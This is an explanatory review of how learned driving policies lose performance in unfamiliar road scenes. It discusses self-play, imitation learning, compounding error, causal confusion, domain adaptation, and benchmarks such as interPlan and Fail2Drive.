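# Driving policies in unfamiliar road scenes: how much performance is lost and how fast fine-tuning restores it

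## Driving policies and what counts as an unseen scene

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a vehicle observes into a planned path or a control action, such as steering. It often drives worse in scenes that differ in kind from those it was trained on. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that drives simulated cars through scenes rebuilt from real traffic recordings. In 10,000 scenes that were not in the training data, an average of 99.8% of the cars reached their goals. When the researchers took 13 scenes in which every car had succeeded and moved the goals behind the cars, success fell to 53.5%. The policy had not trained on either set of scenes, so whether a scene was in the training data does not explain the difference.

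A scene (called a "scenario" in many papers) is a piece of road with its layout, road users, their starting states and a goal for the vehicle. Any of these can be unfamiliar, and how much that matters depends partly on the policy's inputs.

### What a policy takes in and puts out

Many current policies work from sensor data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a driving system as end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to driving output for the final driving task. The inputs are usually camera images, often with lidar (a laser range sensor) or radar, plus the vehicle's own speed and some indication of the route. Early systems converted images from one front camera directly into a steering angle. Most newer ones output a trajectory, a series of future positions that a separate controller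 converts into steering and braking. Engineers can check a trajectory against lane edges and other vehicles before the car follows it, which is hard to do with a steering command alone.

Other policies receive the exact positions of roads and vehicles as numbers directly from the simulator, instead of processing images. Researchers call this information privileged because a real car would have to work it out from its sensors. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy uses such information, but they limit its view to something closer to a human driver's. It receives about 3,000 numbers: its own speed and size, the relative position of its goal, up to 200 points of the road within 50 metres, and the position, heading, speed and size of the other vehicles in that radius. It has no memory of earlier moments. Ten times a second, it picks one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with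 one of thirteen steering angles.

A camera policy must recognise an object and then decide how to respond, whereas a policy that works from simulator data only has to decide how to respond. Its input contains no pixels, so fading light or unusual paint cannot mislead it, but an obstacle of unusual size still can. Results for such a policy therefore do not show how a camera policy would cope with the same scene. Cornelisse and colleagues also built their policy to play the other road users in simulated tests of autonomous vehicles, not to drive a real car, and they left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

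### Imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded expert driving. The data are pairs of an observation $x$ and the path $y$ that the expert then drove. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, write the aim as

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log q(y \mid x;\theta)\right],$$

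where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings and $q$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the expert's path. Training raises the probability of whatever the expert did. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form and treats driving as plain prediction from such pairs. One view of a junction can precede a left turn or a right turn, so many of these policies also receive a route command. Imitation remains the commonest way to train end-to-end policies, as Guan and colleagues report, largely because recordings of human driving are plentiful.

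Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The reward can be as simple as the one Cornelisse and colleagues use, which gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in the simulator, here up to 64 per scene. At first the cars move at random and hit each other. Every car's experience is used to train the shared policy, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. The recordings supply only the map, the starting positions and the goals, and the reward does not depend on the path the human took. Because the policy trains in traffic made up of its own copies, it adapts to their behavior,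 and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how closely their cars resemble real road users.

### Performance and the generalisation gap

A single scene tells little about a policy, so researchers define performance as an expected score over a distribution of scenes, that is, over a specification of which scenes turn up and how often. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, treat a city as such a distribution and define the success rate of a policy $\pi$ in a city $C$ as

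$$\text{success}(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim C}\;\Pr\left[\,\min_{t \le H} d(p_t, g) \le \epsilon \;\middle|\; \xi, \pi\right].$$

The policy drives in many scenes $\xi$ drawn from the city. Its success rate is the fraction of scenes in which the car's position $p_t$ comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of the goal $g$ at some time $t$ within the limit $H$. Cornelisse and colleagues set the limit at 91 steps, about nine seconds, and the distance at two metres. A car that scrapes another car and still arrives counts as a success under this formula, so collisions and departures from the road need separate scores.

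The share of goals reached depends on which cars are counted and how they are weighted. On their training scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues report 99.84% when every scene has equal weight and 99.72% when every car does. Many of those cars start right next to their goals and only have to stay put. Without them the rate is 99.40%, so 0.60% of the remaining cars miss their goals, compared with the 0.16% implied by the headline figure of 99.84%.

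The generalisation gap is the difference between two such scores. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}),$$

where $R$ is the expected score and the two terms restrict the task $\mathcal{M}$ to the training scenes and to the test scenes ($C$ here stands for a set of scenes, or "contexts" in the survey's vocabulary, and no longer for a city). For the policy in the opening case the gap to the 10,000 new scenes is 99.84 minus 99.81, or 0.03 percentage points. Between the 13 scenes with their original goals and the same scenes with goals behind the cars it is 46.5 points. It makes little sense, then, to speak of "the" generalisation gap of a policy without naming the two collections of scenes.

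The survey recommends reporting the gap alongside the test score rather than instead of it, because the gap alone can mislead. A policy that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere, so its gap is zero. A policy with a real weakness can also have a small gap if the test scenes happen to be easier than the training scenes. One remedy for unequal difficulty is to compare scenes in pairs. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this in CARLA, a simulator of artificial towns. Each altered route has a partner at the same location with the same traffic, and only the feature under study differs. The paper reports the drop as a share of the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 25%, whereas the formula above gives 20 points. A reader who compares papers has to check which of the two a table contains.

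### Held-out and out-of-distribution scenes

A held-out scene comes from the same source as the training scenes, but the developers kept it out of training. The 10,000 scenes in the opening case were held-out scenes. An out-of-distribution scene is of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data.

Held-out tests catch memorisation, because a policy that had only stored the right moves for each training scene would fail them. They reveal little about how a policy handles unusual events, which are as rare in a held-out collection as in the training collection. Among about 4.2 million cars in the full set of training scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues counted 0.73% making a U-turn and 1.13% driving in reverse, most of the latter backing out of a parking space. If held-out scenes contain U-turns at the same rate, a policy that failed at every U-turn but drove perfectly otherwise would still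 bring more than 99% of cars to their goals. A score of 99.8% is therefore good evidence that a policy can handle ordinary driving, but almost no evidence that it can make a U-turn.

Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the usual tests in CARLA are built from the same scenario types, objects and road users as the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization of those types.

The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scenes is not sharp. Whether a scene is out-of-distribution depends on the policy's training data, so a roundabout that is exotic for one policy may be routine for another. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three cases. In interpolation, every feature of the test scene lies within the range seen in training. In combinatorial interpolation, each feature is familiar but the combination is new, as when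 a policy that has met both roundabouts and left-hand traffic first meets a roundabout with left-hand traffic. In extrapolation, some feature lies outside the training range. The survey argues that extrapolation will probably be the hardest of the three, and that there is no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly without extra prior knowledge or further adaptation.

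A policy is used zero-shot when it is run in a new setting without further training there. If its performance drops but stays well above failure, as with the 53.5% of goals reached, this is called partial robustness. Fine-tuning means training an already trained policy further on a smaller set of new scenes. It can reduce performance on the old scenes, which is called forgetting.

### Ways in which a scene can be new

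Road layout is the most obvious source of novelty. Roundabouts, very tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks, for example, change the geometry but not the rules of driving.

Appearance and objects can change while the road layout stays the same. Fail2Drive replaces a crossing pedestrian with an animal, alters the texture of stop signs, and turns parked vehicles to unusual angles. These scenes test whether a policy still brakes or steers round as usual when the trigger looks unfamiliar. The benchmark also includes striking objects that require no response, such as a traffic cone in the neighbouring lane. A policy that has learned to link cones with lane changes may swerve unnecessarily.

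Some scenes require behaviour that is rare in the training data. A car may have to stop and wait because both lanes are blocked, or crawl behind people walking in the road. The goals behind the cars are another example. A policy can fail in such a scene even if every object is familiar and it recognises them all correctly.

Other drivers' habits vary from place to place. Wang and colleagues use the term "interaction patterns" for the ways road users move around each other given the road network, junction design and traffic density. The same merge may require more patience in one city than in another. Traffic rules also differ, most obviously in which side of the road people drive on. A policy trained in Boston, where traffic keeps right, has to handle traffic that keeps left in Singapore.

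Changes to a road scene can be sorted by the part of the learning problem they affect, using the terms of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: a new location changes the starting states, weather and light change the observations, the road surface changes how the vehicle responds to its controls, and a new destination changes what earns reward. Moving a policy from the city whose data it was trained on (the source city) to another where it must now drive (the target city) changes several of these at once. The drop in score between the two cities measures the combined effect. Unlike a paired test, it does not show how much of the loss comes from, say, the side of the road traffic drives on and how much from the junctions.

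### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with a recorded one, and the plan does not affect what happens next. A common measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between planned and recorded positions. If the plan drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the error is half a metre, and the next frame of the recording puts the car back where the human driver had it.

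In a closed-loop test the policy drives, and its own actions determine what it meets next. A half-metre error persists, so the car now sees the road from a position that no expert occupied, and its next decision may correct the drift or add to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, says that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulated errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery.

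Guan and colleagues give further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop scoring penalizes valid alternatives, such as going safely at a junction where the human driver waited. Closed-loop results depend on the controller that turns a path into steering and on the simulator's physics. Guan and colleagues also cite evidence that some models do well in open-loop tests by relying on the vehicle's own motion and making little use of their cameras. This makes the effect of a new scene hard to measure, because a policy that hardly uses its cameras will hardly react when the view changes, and its open-loop score could stay respectable for that reason alone.

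Some tests combine features of open-loop and closed-loop testing. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark, sorts tests by what controls the other vehicles and where the policy's observations come from. In an open-loop test, the other vehicles' movements and the observations both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms steer the other vehicles and a simulator generates the observations. *DriveE2E* lets the policy drive while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Those paths make the scene realistic, but a recorded car will not brake for a policy that pulls out in front of it.

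Closed-loop tests give the stronger evidence about driving, but they measure how a policy drives in a simulator, so any errors in how the simulator models sensors and people affect the results.

### Datasets and simulators

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 segments of traffic, each 20 seconds long, from six US cities. Each segment consists of the tracks of road users and a map. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) searched a far larger set of recordings for merges, turns and close encounters, because vehicles in ordinary traffic mostly go straight at constant speed. They cut the segments into 9.1-second scenes.

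The nuScenes dataset is smaller and richer in sensor data. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) selected its 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They designed it mainly for detecting and tracking objects, but planning researchers also use it for open-loop tests.

The nuPlan benchmark combines recorded driving from the United States and Singapore with a closed-loop simulator. It stores scenes by city, which makes it convenient for studying transfer.

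NAVSIM scores planned paths on real sensor recordings for safety, progress and comfort, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Guan and colleagues report that scores of this type track closed-loop results better than plain displacement error does, though these scores can still rank policies differently from closed-loop tests.

CARLA generates all of its streets, traffic, camera images and lidar data. It is the usual simulator for closed-loop research on camera policies, but the objects and scenarios it comes with are limited enough that extensions such as Fail2Drive have had to add new ones.

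GPUDrive runs many recorded scenes in parallel on a graphics processor and can let a policy control every car. Cornelisse and colleagues used it with Waymo's scenes. Wang and colleagues converted nuPlan scenes to the same format, also nine seconds long. The self-play experiment and the city-transfer study therefore use the same simulator, and neither involves a camera.

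## Why policies fail in scenes unlike their training data

A driving policy can fail in a new scene for at least four reasons. Small errors can carry it into positions that the expert driver never occupied. It may respond to something that merely coincided with the right action in training. Its training scenes may have been too similar. The right action may also have changed, as it does where traffic drives on the other side of the road. These causes need different remedies, and more recordings of ordinary driving barely help with most of them, so it is useful to find the cause before collecting data.

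### Compounding error

A cloned policy has trained only on states that the expert visited, and once it drives by itself it can leave them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell on how much this can cost:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total expected cost over $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expert is $\pi^{*}$ and the cloned policy is $\hat\pi$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

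Until its first mistake, the clone has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still in a state that the expert visits, and $\epsilon$ still describes its chance of making a mistake. The probability of any mistake over $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the clone may be in a state that the training data do not cover. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying this total by the probability of a mistake gives the bound $T^{2}\epsilon$.

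A nine-second scene at ten steps per second has $T = 90$ and $T^{2} = 8{,}100$. The bound on the expected number of bad steps is $T^{2}$ times the error rate. With one error per thousand steps, the bound is 8.1 bad steps, compared with an expected 0.09 if errors did not spread. With one error per hundred steps, it is 81 of the 90 steps. Above an error rate of 1/90 (about 1.1%), the bound exceeds the number of steps in the scene and is uninformative. At the same error rate, doubling the length of the scene quadruples the bound.

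This bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach it. That can happen if all the clone's mistakes fall on the first step, where a single mistake can spoil the whole scene. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, many come late and affect few later steps, and the same argument gives at most 4.1 bad steps instead of 8.1. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output becomes the next input. Its formula gives 3.9 expected mistakes in 90 steps at an error rate of 0.001, and about 24 at 0.01.

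The bound also rises in proportion to the error rate $\epsilon$. If an unfamiliar junction raises $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.01, the bound rises tenfold. But $\epsilon$ has to be measured on expert driving in the scenes where the policy will be used, so an error rate measured in Boston can't be used to bound the policy's performance in Singapore.

#### Training on the policy's own states

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, trains a policy on the states it reaches itself. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round the current policy drives, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every state along the way, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. The guarantee becomes

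$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\epsilon_{N} + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states visited during training. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the expert can always repair a mistake at the price of five bad steps. With $T = 90$ and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 0.45 bad steps, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$.

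The researchers tried this in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a very small image. Cloning did not improve as they added more laps by a human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and the controller did not learn from them how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data held no example of what to do right in front of one.

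Several of DAgger's assumptions are doubtful on real roads. On an empty road, $u$ is small because a driver can undo a half-metre drift within a second or two. But a wrong action just before a collision cannot be undone, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the quadratic bound. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which a linear controller can satisfy and a deep network generally does not. Finally, DAgger needs to know what the expert would have done in states that may be dangerous, which is awkward if the expert is a human driver.

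#### How fast errors grow when steering is continuous

The $T^{2}\epsilon$ bound treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a policy that picks one of 91 actions, like the one Cornelisse and colleagues trained. But a steering angle predicted as a real number almost never matches the expert's exactly, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert and the learned policy are both simple and the controlled system is stable. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. The paper also shows that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path. Building on that idea, *Action Chunking and Exploratory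 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes that the expert's demonstrations explore beyond its usual states and that the policy commit to a short sequence of actions at a time.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more optimistic theoretical result for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action. The clone's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most linearly with the task length $T$ if the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the set of policies under consideration contains the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall, scaled to the length of the task, did not increase as the task got longer.

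Human driving doesn't fit those conditions well. The same driver may take a gap one day and wait the next. Humans also look at things outside a camera's field of view, so perhaps no camera policy can reproduce the expert. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but that growth is linear under a condition much like the ability to recover from mistakes. So we can't tell from the theory how fast errors grow for a given car on a given road. In most of these results, though, it helps if the data include recoveries or the road leaves room to correct mistakes.

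#### Cloning and self-play from displaced positions

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares cloned and self-play versions of the same camera-based planner, DrivoR. The cloned version learned from recorded human paths. For the self-play version, the researchers first trained a small teacher policy on exact simulator data. The planner then drove all the vehicles in a simulator that draws the world as plain boxes and strips, and the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each state the planner reached. This is DAgger with software as the expert, which avoids putting a human driver in danger. The researchers then adapted only the image-processing part to real camera images.

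In one illustrated case, both versions start close to the edge of the road. The self-play version slows down and steers back to its lane, while the clone steers too little and leaves the road. Rowe and colleagues give no success rate for such starts, so this example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

Their scores on the second version of NAVSIM are better evidence, because that benchmark has a first stage that starts the car from ordinary positions and a second that starts it from displaced ones. With the simpler variant of the planner, which outputs a single path, the clone scored higher than the self-play version in the first stage (65.2 against 60.9) but lower in the second (38.4 against 45.5). With the stronger variant, which chooses among 64 candidate paths, the clone again scored higher in the first stage (80.9 against 77.8) and lower in the second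 (59.4 against 63.5). This is what one would expect if the clone's weakness is in recovery.

One of the two versions learned from humans and the other from a teacher policy, so they differ in more than their exposure to their own mistakes. A narrower comparison varies the training strategy in the box simulator and tests the resulting policies in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes. Cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning vehicle 30.1, and DAgger with every vehicle under the planner's control 33.2. Most of the improvement, 11.5 of 14.6 points, therefore came with training on the planner's own states, and the rest came with self-play traffic.

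Self-play did not always score higher. In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the stronger clone outscored its self-play counterpart by 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the clone's fast driving, which lets it outrun the hostile cars, while the self-play version yields and gets stuck. Over the whole test, the clone's average speed at collision was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play version.

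### Shortcuts

A policy can match the expert almost perfectly on recordings and still respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only if it brakes, and it brakes only if the light is on, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is masked out, the same network has to use the road to decide when to brake.

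Causal misidentification, more widely known as causal confusion, occurs when a policy relies on nuisance variables, which merely correlate with the expert's action, instead of the action's causes. The correlation arises because the previous state and action influence both the causes and the nuisance variables. It also holds in held-out recordings of the expert driving, so an open-loop test on those recordings cannot expose the problem. The correlation breaks down once the policy's own actions replace the expert's.

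To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of several simple control tasks and games. The extra information ought to have been harmless. In Pong it lowered the policy's error on held-out demonstrations and also lowered its score when it played. They also reproduce results from another group's driving experiment in the graphics of the game GTA V, where one policy received the car's past path and the other did not:

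| Input | Held-out prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that made better predictions on held-out recordings drove about half as far as the other policy and collided nearly twice as often, although the collision counts varied a lot.

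As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose using interventions to separate causes from correlates. They train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Then they either let different versions drive and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about the states in which the versions disagree most. Either approach can work with a few trials. The method assumes that the input comes as separate, meaningful factors. This is roughly true of a list of objects, but pixels would first have to be grouped into such factors.

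#### Editing scenes to find out what a planner relies on

A list of objects also makes it easy to change one thing at a time. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses this to examine a CARLA planner that takes exact object positions as input and imitates a rule-based expert. The planner was strong by the field's standards, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes on which the expert scores about 97.

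In tests, a planner that normally drives around roadworks blocking its lane still planned the same swerve when the roadworks were moved to the opposite lane or to the right-hand side of its own lane. When the cones were removed and the warning sign was left in place, the planner did not react to the sign. Cones had always appeared with the same manoeuvre in training, and the planner had learned to link the two regardless of where the obstacle was.

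In a second series of edits, the researchers rotated the car in place while it was waiting behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic in the other lane. At 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planner's predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving, even though the oncoming traffic was still there. The expert had only begun to turn when the road was clear, so in the training data a turned car coincided with a clear road. The training data already included slightly shifted and rotated positions, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

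Other failures came from the expert's uniform driving. The expert always changed lanes along much the same path, so when the researchers placed the car very close to an obstacle, the planner predicted the usual path straight through it. In a scene where a parked car pulls out, the planner slowed down correctly until it was six metres from the parked car. At shorter distances it predicted a speed of 36 km/h, because no training example had the parked car move so late. The researchers had also left the car's current speed out of the planner's inputs because including it made the driving worse in early trials, which they attribute to causal confusion.

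They recommend training on more varied obstacles and on demonstrations from an expert that varies its manoeuvres and keeps wider safety margins. These suggestions follow from the edits, but they did not train a planner on such data to see whether the shortcuts disappear. Some of the failures may also be specific to CARLA or to this expert. Fail2Drive, a later benchmark from the same group, applies this kind of scene change systematically.

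The study's largest measured loss came from leaving a town out of the training data. The official validation routes are in CARLA's Town 13, and the normal training data include scenes from there. When Gerstenecker and colleagues trained the planner without those scenes, its score on the routes, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The share of the route it completed fell much less, from 90.6% to 83.4%, so the planner mostly kept going but broke more rules or hit more things. The town's unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the training data also became less varied. Town 13 had made up almost 40% of the data, and the researchers repeated other samples to fill the gap. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, but it does show that repeating samples does not make up for the loss of different ones.

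### Too few kinds of training scene

If a policy is trained only on single-lane roads, nothing in its training distinguishes a good way of choosing lanes from a bad one. Many different policies would score equally well on the training scenes, and training does not favour the ones that also work elsewhere. This affects reinforcement learning as much as imitation learning, because a reward only shapes behaviour in the situations the simulator presents.

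In 2021, Li, Peng and colleagues directly tested how the number of training scenes affects performance in new scenes, keeping everything else fixed. They used MetaDrive, a simulator that automatically assembles road maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on increasing numbers of generated maps and tested them on maps outside the training set. Success on the new maps rose with the number of training maps. The experiment is several years old, and maps built from one set of blocks resemble each other more than two cities do.

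A recent experiment shows how bad the opposite extreme can be. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained agents exclusively in CARLA's Town 2, a compact layout with single-lane roads and signalled junctions. They then tested three agents on new routes in Town 2 and in four other towns. The agents had the same kind of network and the same inputs, and differed mainly in their rewards. ChatScene-PPO's reward favours smooth driving. VLM-RL's depends on how closely the scene matches a written description of a safe road, and DriveVLM-RL's adds a vision-language model's descriptions of developing risks. Success means reaching the destination:

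| Agent | Town 2, new routes | Town 1 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Mean of the four other towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 14.3% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 0% | 6.8% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 5.8% |

The agent that did best in Town 2 had the lowest average elsewhere. I would not rely much on this ranking, though. If each town had ten test routes, as Town 2 did, the averages are based on roughly 17, 8 and 7 successes in 120 drives.

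The drop itself is far too large to be chance.

The agents mainly faced a change in layout. Town 4 has a large highway, and Town 5 has roads on several levels. Unfamiliar paint or lighting cannot have misled the agents, because each received a picture of its surroundings from above that the simulator had already sorted into categories such as road and vehicle. Each agent also received its own speed and controls and the next 30 metres of its route.

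Heavier traffic lowered DriveVLM-RL's success rate less than a new town did. When Huang and colleagues doubled the number of vehicles in Town 2 from 20 to 40, the rate fell 24 points, from 57% to 33%. Moving the policy to other towns lowered it by about 51 points.

In new towns, DriveVLM-RL mostly failed without crashing. In Town 1, it succeeded in 3% of drives and had 0.27 collisions per drive. A collision ends the drive, so about 70% of drives must have ended some other way, for example because the car got stuck or strayed more than three metres from the centre of its lane. In all four towns, it collided at lower speeds than the other two agents, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h. It evidently kept some of its caution in the new towns but lost most of its ability to finish a route.

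Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of training towns, so their experiment cannot show how many would have been enough. Their agents were also far from reliable even in the scenes they trained on, and a stronger policy might lose less performance in new ones. Together with the MetaDrive results, their result supports adding new kinds of road layout to the training data before adding more hours of driving on the old ones.

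### A changed right answer

Sometimes no single way of driving is right in both the old scenes and the new ones, although the remedies so far assume there is one. For example, drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign permits it. The switch from driving on the right in Boston to driving on the left in Singapore is more drastic.

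A bound from the theory of domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one source of data to another, makes the difficulty precise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, consider a rule $h$ that makes yes-or-no decisions. In a slightly simplified notation, they show that

$$e_{\text{target}}(h) \le e_{\text{source}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

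The first two terms are the rule's error rates in the target and source cities. $D$ measures how different the two cities' inputs are: take any two rules under consideration, compare how often they disagree with each other in each city, and find the pair for which this differs most. The last term is the best joint error,

$$\lambda = \min_{h'}\left[e_{\text{source}}(h') + e_{\text{target}}(h')\right],$$

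the lowest combined error that any one rule can reach in both cities.

To prove the bound, let $h^{*}$ be the rule with the lowest combined error in the two cities. In the target city, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^{*}$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most $D$ more often than in the source city, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding $D$, the error of $h^{*}$ in the target city, and the errors of both rules in the source city gives the bound.

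Many adaptation methods try to reduce $D$ by training the part of the network that processes images until its output, the features, looks the same for both cities. This makes sense if the new city differs only in appearance, such as its light or buildings, because $\lambda$ is then small and a rule that works in one city should work in the other.

This method fails when the driving side changes. Suppose a policy must decide whether to take the right-hand side of a two-way street, and training has made the features of Boston and Singapore streets identical, so $D$ is zero. Any rule based on those features must give the same answer in both cities, but the correct answer is yes in Boston and no in Singapore. Its error rates in the two cities therefore add up to 1, and a policy that is always right in Boston would always be wrong in Singapore. Because this sum is the same for every rule, $\lambda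 = 1$ and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

The same reasoning applies when only some answers change. If 20% of decisions look alike in both cities but need opposite answers, a rule that makes no errors in the source city gets at least 20% of its decisions wrong in the target city. Matching the features more closely cannot lower this error rate, and can raise it by removing cues that distinguish the two cities, such as road markings or the direction of parked cars.

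So the policy needs an input that indicates the driving side. With this input, one rule can be right in both cities and $\lambda$ can fall to zero. But the input also makes the cities easy to tell apart, so $D$ becomes large and the bound still gives no useful guarantee. A policy trained only in Boston has never received the input set to "left", so its training has not taught it to respond correctly. It needs recordings from the target city, a reward for driving well there, or a hand-built rule. For example, engineers could mirror the scene, let the policy plan as if it were in Boston, and mirror the plan back, although signs and some junction rules do not mirror.

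How much the correct driving behavior changes between cities also depends on how engineers describe the task. The rule "keep right" fails in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, but "stay in a lane whose traffic flows your way" works both there and in cities that drive on the right, provided the input includes each lane's direction.

The bound covers only part of driving. It concerns separate yes-or-no decisions, whereas a planner outputs a path, and extending the bound to paths requires a suitable measure of error. Calculating $\lambda$ also requires knowing the right answers in the target city. Most importantly, the theory treats each city as a fixed collection of inputs, but in a closed-loop test the inputs depend on the policy. Choosing the wrong side at one junction changes what the car meets afterwards, so errors can still compound as Ross and Bagnell described, even when the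 error rate on separate decisions is low.

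## Measuring the loss on new layouts, objects and behaviours

The usual CARLA tests reuse the scene types from training, so PlanT 2.0 could score well on them and still swerve for cones in the wrong lane. Measuring how much performance a policy loses in unfamiliar scenes requires test scenes that differ from the training scenes in a known way, and a comparison in which nothing else changes.

### Altered recordings in interPlan

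The interPlan benchmark provides new scenes but not the comparison needed to measure the loss. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built it for *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* by altering recorded nuPlan scenes. To some scenes they added traffic cones, crashed cars, or pedestrians who step out as the car approaches. In others they gave the car a destination that requires a lane change. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The planners tested receive exact object positions instead of sensor data, and none had trained on the altered scenes.

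Hallgarten and colleagues also tried the simpler method of searching the recordings for hard scenes. They ran PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the centre of its lane, on nuPlan's usual test scenes and found 51 in which it scored below 60%. Twenty of these involved simulation faults, such as placing the car off the road at the start. In another eight, the simulated traffic drove dangerously, and 13 were basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars, and they trace some of those to the simulator too.

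PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary scenes and 42 on the altered ones, the best result among the eight existing planners tested. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic* (2026), a serious violation such as an at-fault collision sets a scene's score to zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort.

Novelty is only part of the reason for the 50-point drop. The two averages come from different places with different traffic, and Hallgarten and colleagues also changed the scoring so that a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. A planner can also get a decent score without doing what the scene required. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but it scored 62 in the lane-change scenes because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

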